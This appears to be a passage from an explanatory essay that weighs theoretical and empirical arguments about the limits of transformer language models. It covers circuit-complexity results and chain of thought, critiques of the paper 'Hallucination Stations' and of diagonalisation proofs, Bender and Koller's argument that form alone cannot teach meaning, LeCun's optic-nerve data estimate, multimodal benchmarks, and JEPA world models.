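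Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) show in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that the same difficulty occurs in more familiar tasks, such as following a Python program that swaps values or a story in which people trade coins. It also occurs in chess if each move is written as a pair of squares, though standard notation may make the pieces easier to track.

Even if the conjecture is true, the limit applies only to a transformer that has to work for inputs of every length. A transformer could reduce a list of 1,024 swaps in ten rounds by combining neighbours into 512 double swaps, then 256 quadruple ones, and so on. If each layer carries out one round, 20 layers are enough for about a million swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal noted in 2022 that the theorem does not rule out a practical transformer solving hard problems when the input is short enough.

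### What a chain of thought adds

The 2022 theorem does not cover a model that reads its own output. With a chain of thought, a model can write down the ball's position after every swap, so each new step needs only the previous position and the next swap. How much this helps depends on how many steps the model may write for an input of n tokens.

| Steps written | If n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
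|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | only problems in TC⁰ |
| proportional to log n | about 10 | still only problems in TC⁰ |
| proportional to n | about 1,000 | shuffles of any length, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| up to a power of n, such as n² | 1,000,000 | exactly the problems in P |
| unlimited | no limit | anything a computer can |

The second row comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. The next two come from Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*.

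Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve every problem in P by showing how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a head that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token the transformer writes records the symbol written, the direction the head moved, and the machine's internal state for one step. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up past movements to get the head's position, uses attention to find the last time the head was there, and reads the symbol from that token. A computation of T steps therefore takes about T tokens.

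The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly generalised version of the usual normalisation step. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that later work also proved the result for unlimited steps with ordinary softmax attention. But Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large model a polynomial number of times is probably impractical.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that extra steps keep adding power. When r(n) is at least n, transformers allowed r(n)¹·⁰¹ steps can solve some problem that no transformer can solve in r(n) steps. Unlike the result about cups, this theorem does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

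LeCun's objection therefore holds for a single token and for an answer given without intermediate steps, but not for a model that can write as many steps as the problem needs. In experiments by Li and colleagues, transformers that wrote a chain of thought needed only a few layers to solve tasks such as combining permutations, while those that had to answer directly needed a very large number of layers or failed.

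### Do other neural networks have the same limits?

A classical recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates an internal state after each. It can track the cups with a single layer because the number of updates grows with the input. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so seven bits of memory are enough. The TC⁰ limit therefore does not apply to all gradient-trained networks.

Recurrent networks have a different weakness, which is their fixed memory. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, note that a network with B bits of state has at most 2ᴮ states, however long the input. Checking whether two strings of n bits are equal takes at least 2ⁿ states, so the network fails once the strings are longer than B bits. A transformer can look back and compare the strings position by position. If the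 conjecture about TC⁰ is true, each architecture can therefore do something in one pass that the other cannot.

State-space models such as Mamba look recurrent but are designed to process all tokens in parallel during training. Their state h changes by the rule

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the current input and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are matrices. Merrill and colleagues proved that Mamba and an earlier model, S4, can solve only problems in TC⁰, just like transformers. In S4, the matrix A is the same at every token, so it cannot depend on which swap comes next. In Mamba it does depend on the token, but it is diagonal, so it can rescale the numbers in the state without exchanging them. In their experiments, transformers, S4 and Mamba all failed to learn permutation tracking with a fixed number of layers, while a recurrent network learned it with one.

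Merrill and colleagues also found a small repair. If the matrix depends on the input and need not be diagonal, a single layer can express permutation tracking, and it did learn the task. They describe the repaired model as about as easy to run in parallel as other state-space models. This partly answers a speculation in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether the repaired model would work well in a large language model.

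A chain of thought helps some architectures more than others. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the model reads a number and then a series of lookup tables. It has to look up the number in the first table, the result in the second, and so on. With L layers and L + 3 tables, the memory a state-space model needs grows with the size of the tables. Reasoning after the input ends does not remove this requirement, because by then the model has only a compressed summary of the tables. If the model can write notes while it reads, one layer is enough. The timing matters less for a transformer, which can look back at the whole input.

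#### Loops and latent reasoning

A looped transformer passes its vectors through the same layers repeatedly. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, proved that a transformer has the power of TC¹, a class that contains NC¹, when its number of loops is proportional to log n. A transformer that writes out the same number of steps instead stays within TC⁰. In the cups example, a looped transformer can combine all neighbouring pairs of swaps at once in each loop, so 1,024 swaps take about ten loops, while a written chain that follows the ball one swap at a time takes about 1,024 steps. Xu and Sato proved the same for latent reasoning of the kind Coconut uses.

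The advantage holds only if the number of loops grows with the length of the input, so Huginn with a fixed 32 repetitions remains in TC⁰ when it answers in one pass. The network may also need much longer vectors for longer inputs, and every loop recomputes the whole sequence.

Written reasoning also has an advantage over latent reasoning, so neither method is stronger at everything. A model that reasons in writing picks its tokens partly at random, and Xu and Sato show that it can use this randomness to estimate how many solutions a problem has, in cases where latent reasoning without randomness probably cannot.

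### What training finds

A proof that suitable weights exist does not guarantee that gradient descent will find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn permutation tracking with a chain of thought by gradient descent on short examples. But the trained model can only solve problems up to a constant factor longer than those in training, because similar-looking parts of a long input draw attention away from the relevant ones.

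The same paper proves that the model can overcome this by training on its own solutions. In each round, it trains on problems of one length and learns to solve problems twice as long, so after ten rounds it can solve problems about a thousand times as long as those it started with.

Without such help, training often produces a less general solution than the architecture allows. In tests with permutations of five objects, *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models (2026)* found that transformers learned largely separate solutions for each length of input, and that Mamba did so to a lesser extent. So a model that has learned to follow ten swaps may have learned little that helps it follow eleven. No theorem about TC⁰ predicts this, because the result concerns how the model uses its training examples.

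The theorems are hard to test by looking at a model's mistakes, because a model may fail at a task its architecture can express and succeed at short versions of a task its architecture cannot solve in general.

### "Hallucination Stations"

The most widely reported complexity argument against LLMs is in *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025), which concludes that LLMs and the agents built on them cannot correctly carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity, or check whether others have done so.

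They first estimate that a model performs about N² × d operations on an input of N tokens, each represented by d numbers. This is roughly the number needed to compare every token with every other. They also report that Llama-3.2-3B performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token input. That model has d = 3,072, so their formula gives only about 890,000. Nearly all the work is in other parts of the network, which use about two operations per weight for each token. The N² term dominates when inputs are long enough, so the discrepancy does not refute the argument, but it makes the formula a poor guide to how much work a real model does.

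The more serious problem is that Sikka and Sikka compare the computation a whole task requires with the computation behind a single token. N² × d is the computation needed to produce one token, as they acknowledge when they describe "each token obtained as a result of" such a calculation. A model that writes 10,000 tokens does the calculation about 10,000 times.

#### The three examples

Sikka and Sikka's first example is listing every string of k tokens from a given set. With two tokens there are 2ᵏ strings, so the work grows exponentially. But the length of the answer also grows exponentially, and a model does more work when it writes a longer answer. They say that a model also cannot work out how many such strings there are, but that takes one short calculation, which for k = 10 is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

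The paper's second example is multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ multiplications by the usual method. The paper claims that a model will fail when the matrices are larger than its vocabulary, but vocabulary size is irrelevant. By the paper's own estimate of N² × d operations, the model has more than enough. The prompt has to contain all 2n² entries, so N is at least 2n², and N² × d is at least 4n⁴ × d. For n = 100, the task takes a million multiplications, while N² alone is at least 400 million. A model may still make mistakes, but this count gives no reason to expect them.

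The third example concerns agents that check each other's work. Sikka and Sikka would verify that a route through 20 cities is the shortest by comparing it with all the alternatives, roughly 10¹⁷ routes. Any computer that used this method would have to compare just as many routes. A method from the 1960s, which stores the best partial routes, needs only about 400 million steps, and an agent could write and run a program that uses it. Checking an answer is also often much easier than finding one, as with a proof in Lean.

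#### The theorem and its proof

*Hallucination Stations* concludes in Theorem 1 that an LLM or LLM-based agent "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response" if its prompt is N tokens long and contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, where n is less than N. The proof uses the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns published in 1965. They proved that a computer given sufficiently more time can solve some problems that it cannot solve with less.

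This does not prove the conclusion, for three reasons. First, a task of n³ steps can take fewer than N² × d operations, as the matrices show. Second, the hierarchy theorem guarantees only that some problems are out of reach, and that any method that runs too fast for such a problem gets some inputs wrong. It does not imply that every response is wrong, and Sikka and Sikka allow that a model may "accidentally be correct". Third, the time limit has to cover all the work an agent does, including every token it writes and every program it runs.

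Le and colleagues give a correct version. They limit the total number of written steps and prove that some problems need more. An agent can respond by writing more steps.

Tools further extend what a model can compute. Zubić and colleagues proved that even a recurrent model with a small, fixed memory can carry out any computation if it can read, write and move along an unlimited tape. A tool with fixed memory would not have this effect. The result shows what a model with suitable weights could do, but not whether a trained agent would use the tape correctly.

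#### The reply about reasoning models

Sikka and Sikka anticipate the objection that reasoning models write many tokens before they answer. They do not believe this overcomes the limits, and give two reasons, but they describe their view as an intuition to analyse in later work.

One objection is that each token still comes from the same limited operation, and a single step of the reasoning may be too hard for it. But a model can split a hard step into easier ones. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that every computation in P can be split into steps small enough for one pass. The model may fail to find the right steps, but the cause would then be what it learned rather than a limit on its operations.

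The other reason is that models have too small a token budget for many complex tasks. This is true of some tasks, but it is a claim about how much computation a task takes. Sikka and Sikka cite Apple's experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, but Meyerson and colleagues solved a million-move version of the puzzle, which shows that a whole system is not limited to the token budget of a single response. With 100 disks, the puzzle takes about 10³⁰ moves, and even a conventional computer making a billion moves per second would need some 40 trillion years.

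Sikka and Sikka also write that their paper concerns "individual LLMs" and that several working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". Many agents call a model repeatedly or use several models, so this concession removes much of the support for their conclusion about agents.

#### How the press reported it

The paper appeared in July 2025 and attracted little attention until *Wired* covered it months later. Briefly's digest of that article, *The Math on AI Agents Doesn't Add Up*, quotes Vishal Sikka, one of the paper's two authors, on agents: "There is no way they can be reliable". The paper is more cautious and recommends extreme care when a task requires accuracy.

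Later reports went further, though *AI Agents Are Poised to Hit a Mathematical Wall, Study Finds* kept the qualification that the limit applies beyond a certain complexity. Landymore's headline, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, left it out, and the article described that level of complexity as "pretty low". The paper does not measure how complex ordinary work is. Claude Fable 5.2's later score on the Remote Labor Index is hard to reconcile with Landymore's headline.

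### Theorems that apply to every computer

Other theorems are correct but have much less to do with language models than their papers' titles suggest. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define hallucination as any difference between a model's answers and those of a "ground truth function", which gives the correct answer to every question. They prove that no LLM can avoid it completely.

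Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, set out the argument, known as diagonalisation. They number all the models in some list that a computer can generate, and all possible questions. They then define the truth so that the correct answer to question 0 differs from model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong.

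The proof defines the correct answers based on the models' answers, so it gives no reason to expect a mistake on any question that people actually ask, such as what the capital of France is. A program that is not on the proof's list of models can get every answer right by following the recipe that defines them.

Mohsin and colleagues also use an existing problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Mohsin and colleagues use this result to show that a model that always answers yes or no must be wrong in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only finitely many, someone could store the right answers to those in a table, and the model and table together would solve Turing's problem.

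Infinitely many mistakes can still be rare, just as there are infinitely many powers of ten but they are rare among the whole numbers. The theorem also assumes that the model has to answer. A model that outputs "I don't know" when it cannot determine the answer would leave many questions unanswered, but it would not be hallucinating in the ordinary sense.

Mohsin and colleagues note that these results do not depend on the architecture or training method. They apply equally to transformers, recurrent networks, hand-coded programs and any computable system that critics might propose instead, so they give no reason to prefer one over another.

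## Is the fault in training on text?

The limits in those theorems hold whatever a network trains on. Other critics make two separate arguments against training on text. One is that no amount of text can teach a system what words mean. The other is that text carries too little information about the physical world.

### Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a language model cannot learn meaning because it trains only on form. They define form as the observable side of language, such as letters or sounds, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. The relation is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker can use it to convey. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i, but the model's training data contains only e. Their argument covers any system trained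 only to predict strings, in whatever order, so it would apply to a text diffusion model as much as to GPT.

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an undersea cable. The octopus is brilliant at finding patterns but has never seen the islands. It taps the cable, learns to predict one person's replies, and then takes that person's place. It can manage small talk, but when the other person is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what the words refer to. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller asked it a similar question.

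The sensible answers that today's chatbots give to such questions don't refute the argument, because few chatbots learn from form alone. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photos, or even from code that contains tests, since a test specifies what a program should output. Developers also train chatbots on human ratings and on whether the programs they write run. A clear refutation would need a model trained only to predict text.

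The argument is also hard to refute. Bender and Koller make a testable prediction, that a text-only system would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". But they also discuss translation systems trained on separate texts in two languages, with no translated pairs. They write that if such systems became as good as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, or else accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If critics can always choose the second explanation, a system's success on a test does little to refute the argument.

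### What text-trained networks represent

Bender and Koller also argue that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies to keep up the deception. Experiments with the board game Othello count against this. Researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without showing it a board. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal vectors. *From Tokens to States* (2026) reports that linear probes recover the whole board with over 99% accuracy. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the vectors to flip a disc. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) reports that this reliably changed the moves that followed. The same paper cites evidence that models trained on ordinary text arrange cities by location and historical figures by date.

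These networks do more than store replies. But the researchers, not the network, matched the vectors to a real board, and Bender and Koller could say that the network lacks this link. Othello is also an easy case, because the list of moves completely determines the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that the real world is open-ended and noisy, so a model that can track a board may not be able to track the world.

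A model can also perform well with a poor internal map. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (Jiang, 2026) describes a 2024 study of a language model trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi rides. The model gave reasonable routes but planned detours badly.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared language models with vision models. For each word, they computed the direction in a network's internal vectors that most increases its tendency to produce that word. Different networks use different coordinates, so they fitted a rotation to align the directions for some words and tested it on others. In Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, they subtracted the "dog" direction from the "elephant" direction. They then used the rotation to convert the result to the coordinates of Qwen3-VL-2B, which reads images, and added it to that model's vectors for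 a photo of a dog. Qwen's output then described an elephant.

Qwen's training on both images and text might explain the match, but the method also worked with image classifiers that had never trained on text. A rotation fitted on fewer than 600 class names also worked for 120 other classes, and a word's rotated vector raised the score of the right class above almost all others.

Text therefore seems to contain much of the information about how kinds of objects relate to one another. But the researchers had to provide several hundred matched names to link the text to images, so a weaker version of Bender and Koller's point still holds. The link has to come from outside the text, though a modest number of examples can establish it for many other words too. The experiment is also only about naming objects, which a network could do well without being able to predict how a glass falls.

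### The optic-nerve calculation

LeCun argues that a four-year-old has received far more data through sight than an LLM's training text contains. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimates that the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes per second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, which gives about 10¹⁵ bytes. He compares this with 2 × 10¹³ bytes for an LLM's training text, or 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each.

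Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, explains that the figure of 20 megabytes per second comes from two million nerve fibres carrying 10 bytes per second each. LeCun later assumed one byte per second per fibre, which gives 2 megabytes per second and about 10¹⁴ bytes in total. Some reports mix the two versions. The Decoder's article on LeCun's debate with the physicist Adam Brown combines the newer total with the older rate, which would give a total ten times as large.

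The table compares the child's total with two amounts of text, again at two bytes per token. The last row assumes that the optic nerves carry about 1 megabit per second, the low end of other estimates, which go up to about 10 megabits per second.

| Assumed rate | Bytes by age four | Compared with 10 trillion tokens | Compared with 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 megabytes per second | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 58 times | 19 times |
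| 2 megabytes per second | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 5.8 times | 1.9 times |
| 1 megabit per second | 7.2 × 10¹² | 0.4 times | 0.1 times |

At 2 megabytes per second, the child's total is comparable to a large modern text corpus. If a child and an LLM receive similar amounts of data and the child learns more about physics, the reason would have to be the kind of data or the way the child learns, rather than the amount of data, and only the kind of data is a fault of text.

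Raw bytes are a poor measure of useful information. At 2 megabytes per second, an hour of looking at a blank wall comes to 7.2 gigabytes, about as much as 14,000 books of half a megabyte each. Fridman raised a similar objection, that language is already highly compressed. According to Le's notes, LeCun's answer to this kind of point is that a network needs redundancy to learn by prediction. He is right that some redundancy helps. Most of each video frame follows from the one before, so a network can learn that objects persist and move smoothly, whereas perfectly compressed data would look random. But the byte count is the same for an hour of blank wall as for an hour of falling cups, from which a network could learn more about how objects move.

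In the forum discussion *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, one contributor argues that the comparison should include blind and deafblind people. Someone blind from birth receives almost none of these 10¹⁴ bytes but still learns that dropped objects fall, so vision isn't essential for learning basic physics. Touch and movement may be essential, however, and neither is text, so the example of blind people doesn't show that text is enough.

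LeCun's conclusion is weaker than the claim that text can never be enough. In the 2024 interview he said that prediction can "probably" produce a world model, but that predicting words "most probably" can't. He also accepted that a simulated environment could provide the grounding he thinks intelligence needs.

### What changes when a model also trains on images

The leading models now train on images as well as text, and some also train on audio and video. In a common design, a program cuts each image into small squares, and a network turns each square into a vector like the ones that represent text tokens. A 224 by 224 pixel image, cut into squares 16 pixels wide, becomes 196 vectors. The transformer applies attention to these vectors in the same way as it does to text, and gradient descent still adjusts the weights.

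Critiques of text-only training don't apply to a transformer trained on images as well as text, but critiques of transformers or gradient descent still apply in full. In 2024, LeCun told Fridman that visual extensions to language models were "basically hacks", partly because the models hadn't trained on video, so his objection had already moved beyond the absence of images.

These models are now very uneven at visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, GPT-6 Astra answered 94.2% of questions about relative position correctly, against 87.2% for people. On questions involving a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near another, the scores were 85.6% and 71.3%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough. The models had no built-in 3D component, which suggests general training can produce considerable spatial skill.

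*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all four versions of a question correctly every time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. The researchers chose questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the 73% partly reflects those models' weaknesses.

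The gap is much wider when the answer isn't directly visible. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, asked 522 questions about what a picture or video implies. People scored 93.1% and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. One question in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) is whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf. They would fit in the existing spaces, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered no on all three attempts. Video was harder than still images for 23 of the 25 models, by 7.3 percentage points on average.

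Guo and colleagues attribute 53% of the failures to perception, 41% to inferring something unseen, and only 5% to faulty reasoning. That fits LeCun's view that language models are weakest where text helps least. But the models did worst on social understanding, which people have written a great deal about. Scores are also rising quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2%, and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 46.6%. The remaining errors could come from too little visual training, the way the models encode images, or something deeper, and these benchmarks can't show which.

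### Does predicting tokens fail on continuous data?

LeCun's revised objection would still apply to a model trained on unlimited video. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he argues that predicting the next word works because a vocabulary is finite, so a model can give every word a probability. Nobody can do this for every possible video frame. He says that trying to "tokenize the world" by cutting video into squares and predicting the next few frames does not work very well.

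A colour video frame of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has about 10⁴⁷³⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. A text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, also far too many to list. A language model avoids having to list them by predicting one token at a time, and a model can treat the pieces of a picture the same way. Digital video already consists of whole numbers, so the need for discrete tokens doesn't rule this out. The practical questions are how much detail the tokens lose and how much computation they take.

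A model can also avoid discrete tokens. Diffusion models for images start with noise and remove it in small steps. They can produce samples from a complicated distribution without assigning a probability to every possible picture. Sampling also avoids an old problem with predicting video. If a ball might roll left or right with equal probability, a network trained to minimise the average squared error will predict a blur of both, whereas a diffusion model can generate one or the other.

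LeCun's stronger point is that much of the detail in video is unpredictable and irrelevant. When a camera pans across a room, no model can predict the texture of a carpet that hasn't come into view, but a network trained to predict every pixel uses capacity on it anyway. His remedy is JEPA, which predicts an abstract representation instead. His argument is about efficiency, and it applies to diffusion models that predict pixels as well as to models that predict discrete tokens.

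In 2024, LeCun told Fridman that generative models, which predict the input itself, could not produce the kind of world model needed for planning. Two systems that Jiang describes test this claim. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates interactive scenes that a user can explore for several minutes. It can therefore predict how a scene changes in response to actions, though a scene can be convincing even if its physics is wrong. Dreamer 4, also from DeepMind, is the better test because it uses its predictions to choose actions. It learned a model of the game Minecraft from recordings of people playing, practised inside that model, and could then mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions.

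Dreamer 4 refutes the claim that a generative model can't support planning at all. It also partly supports LeCun's advice because, according to its lead developer, Danijar Hafner, it learns from pixels but can make its predictions in an abstract space. Its success in Minecraft, a world of simple blocks, doesn't show whether the method would work in real kitchens.

#### Robots

Robot control is another test, because movements are continuous. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, was a vision-language model that output a robot's actions as tokens, rounding each part of a movement to one of 256 values. Over a range of half a metre, those values are about two millimetres apart. RT-2 succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar situations, against 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. Physical Intelligence's π0, from 2024, could fold laundry and clear tables using an added component that produces continuous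 movements by a method closely related to diffusion. Discrete tokens can therefore control a robot, and designers who want smoother movements can replace the action tokens while keeping the transformer and gradient descent.

Robots are still far less general than language models. The Decoder quotes LeCun as saying that no robot can clear a dinner table, but π0 had already done a limited version of this after training on demonstrations. His later claims, in ifeng's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), an October report of a speech in Seoul, are harder to dispute. He says that no robot can do a task it hasn't been trained for and that no car can drive itself in all conditions, while a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within set areas.

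The comparison with a teenager shows how much more practice machines need, but not why. A new driver has spent more than 15 years moving around and watching traffic. Robot developers have nothing like the internet's store of text, because someone has to record most demonstrations on a physical machine. One would therefore expect a shortage of suitable data to slow progress in robotics, even if nothing were wrong with predicting tokens.

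## Are the replacements that critics propose still gradient-trained deep learning?

JEPA, LeCun's alternative to predicting tokens or pixels, is a neural network that learns by gradient descent, and its best-known versions are transformers. It changes what the network predicts and how a system chooses its actions. Other proposed successors to today's language models change other parts, such as attention or the separation between training and use, but nearly all keep gradient descent.

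### How a JEPA learns

A JEPA has an encoder, which turns an input into vectors called a representation. It usually also has a predictor, which uses the representation of one part of the input to predict the representation of another. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a version that Meta trained on internet video. The training program cuts each clip into small patches and hides some of them from the encoder. The loss for the hidden patches is

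‖P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)‖₁

In this formula, x is the visible part of the clip, m marks the hidden positions, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. Ē(y) is the target, which a second encoder computes from the complete clip. The bars mean the sum of absolute differences. If the predictor gives (0.2, 0.9) for a patch and the target is (0.5, 1.0), the loss is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The loss doesn't compare pixels, so the encoder can leave out unpredictable details.

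Next-token training takes its targets from the text, but a JEPA computes its own, which makes a failure called collapse possible. If the encoder outputs (0, 0) for every video, the predictor can reach zero loss by always predicting (0, 0), even though the representation contains no information. In a milder form of collapse, the encoder's outputs vary in only a few directions.

V-JEPA 2 prevents collapse by making the second encoder a slowly moving average of the first. After each training step, its weights change by a rule such as

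θ̄ ← 0.999 θ̄ + 0.001 θ

and gradient descent never adjusts them directly. Training therefore can't lower the loss simply by making the targets easier. This works in practice, but researchers don't fully understand why. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) replaces the moving average with a separate encoder that has finished training and stays fixed, and reports better accuracy for the same amount of computation.

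*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) instead adds a term to the loss that penalises collapse. The term pushes the vectors towards an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud with the same spread in every direction. A cloud has this shape exactly when its projection onto every line is a standard bell curve. At each training step, the program projects a batch of vectors onto many random lines and measures how far each projection is from a bell curve. A collapsed encoder puts all the vectors at one point, so every projection is a single spike and the penalty is large. Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, under some assumptions, this shape minimises the worst-case error on tasks the developers haven't chosen yet.

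In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) found that the penalty doesn't achieve its target in practice, and that the target conflicts with the other part of the loss. Their looser version matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photos, with 4.7 times fewer passes over the data, and ended 1.8 percentage points higher. This dispute, still unsettled, is about which error gradient descent should minimise. LeJEPA doesn't require a transformer, since Balestriero and LeCun also used it to train convolutional networks, an older design for images.

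There is some direct evidence that predicting representations helps. In *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), the first V-JEPA did better than every pixel-predicting network it was compared with that used the same size of transformer, which suggests that the objective made the difference. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026), Cui, Zhang and colleagues show that a small representation leaves out more of what matters, while a large one takes more data to learn. In their experiments, predicting representations was more robust than predicting the input when observations were unpredictable or the planning task was hard.

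### Planning by minimising a cost

Filling in hidden patches doesn't tell a robot what to do. For that, Assran and colleagues froze V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Given the current frame, the arm's position and a possible action, it predicts the representation of the next frame. To use it, a person supplies a picture of the goal, and the system searches for the actions that minimise

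cost(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; z_now) − z_goal‖₁

where z_now and z_goal are the representations of the current frame and the goal picture. In one test the search started with 800 random candidates. The predictor estimated the result of each, and the program kept the best ones and drew new candidates near them, for ten rounds. The arm then carried out the first action, the camera took a new picture, and the search started again.

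The researchers tested this on robot arms in two labs that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot actions. Each figure below covers 20 trials.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
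| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The differences are large on most tasks, but they don't isolate the effect of the objective. Octo had learned from more than a million robot recordings, and V-JEPA 2 from a million hours of general video. The pick-and-place tasks also came with pictures of two intermediate goals, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

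The comparison with Cosmos, a diffusion model that generates video, is more relevant to LeCun's argument. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates. At those speeds, a pick-and-place task of 18 actions would take 72 minutes with Cosmos and about five with V-JEPA 2-AC. Cosmos never completed such a task, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of trials with a cup and 50% with a box in the same lab. This supports LeCun's claim that generating video is an inefficient way to plan, at least with the Cosmos model of the time.

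V-JEPA 2-AC still has two features that LeCun criticises in language models. It is trained with teacher forcing, and it is autoregressive when it plans several steps ahead. Assran and colleagues list the resulting accumulation of errors as a limitation, and they added a loss on two-step predictions to reduce it. So replacing tokens with representations does not remove the problem behind LeCun's error formula. Observing the world again after each action does help, much as a proof checker helps a language model.

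Later JEPA planners are much smaller and faster. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-million-parameter model on a single graphics chip in a few hours. Its encoder and predictor are both transformers, and it plans up to 48 times faster than a JEPA that uses a large pretrained encoder. It also did better than that JEPA on two simulated tasks, pushing a block and moving a cube, when both had equal computation for planning. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) reduces the computation needed for searching by training networks to propose good actions. One of these is a transformer that generates actions autoregressively, and the world model predicts the result of each action before the transformer proposes the next. *LeWAM* (2026) also tests a JEPA on physical robots. It produces actions by flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion.

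### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). AMI Labs says it is developing world models that predict representations, as V-JEPA 2-AC does. It also says generative models have been astonishingly successful on language, so its argument is about other kinds of data.

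Since then, AMI staff have still published mostly on vision and small-scale planning. *LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026) trained video encoders with LeJEPA's penalty, and three of its authors list AMI Labs as an affiliation. The encoders matched or beat V-JEPA 2 after the same number of passes over the same data, with 5.6 to 20.8 times less computation. Much of the reduction came from discarding 95% of the patches at random, which also raised accuracy on ImageNet from 33.9% to 47.6%. The method trains the encoder to give cropped views of a clip nearly the same representation as the whole clip, without a separate predictor.

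LeCun also still publishes with New York University. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a model that adapts while it plans, for example when an object is lighter than expected.

AMI Labs has said little about products. Michael Rabbat, its vice president of world models, said in September 2026 that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The published results show cheaper training and useful robot skills but nothing like the general abilities of a language model, perhaps only because the company is less than a year old.

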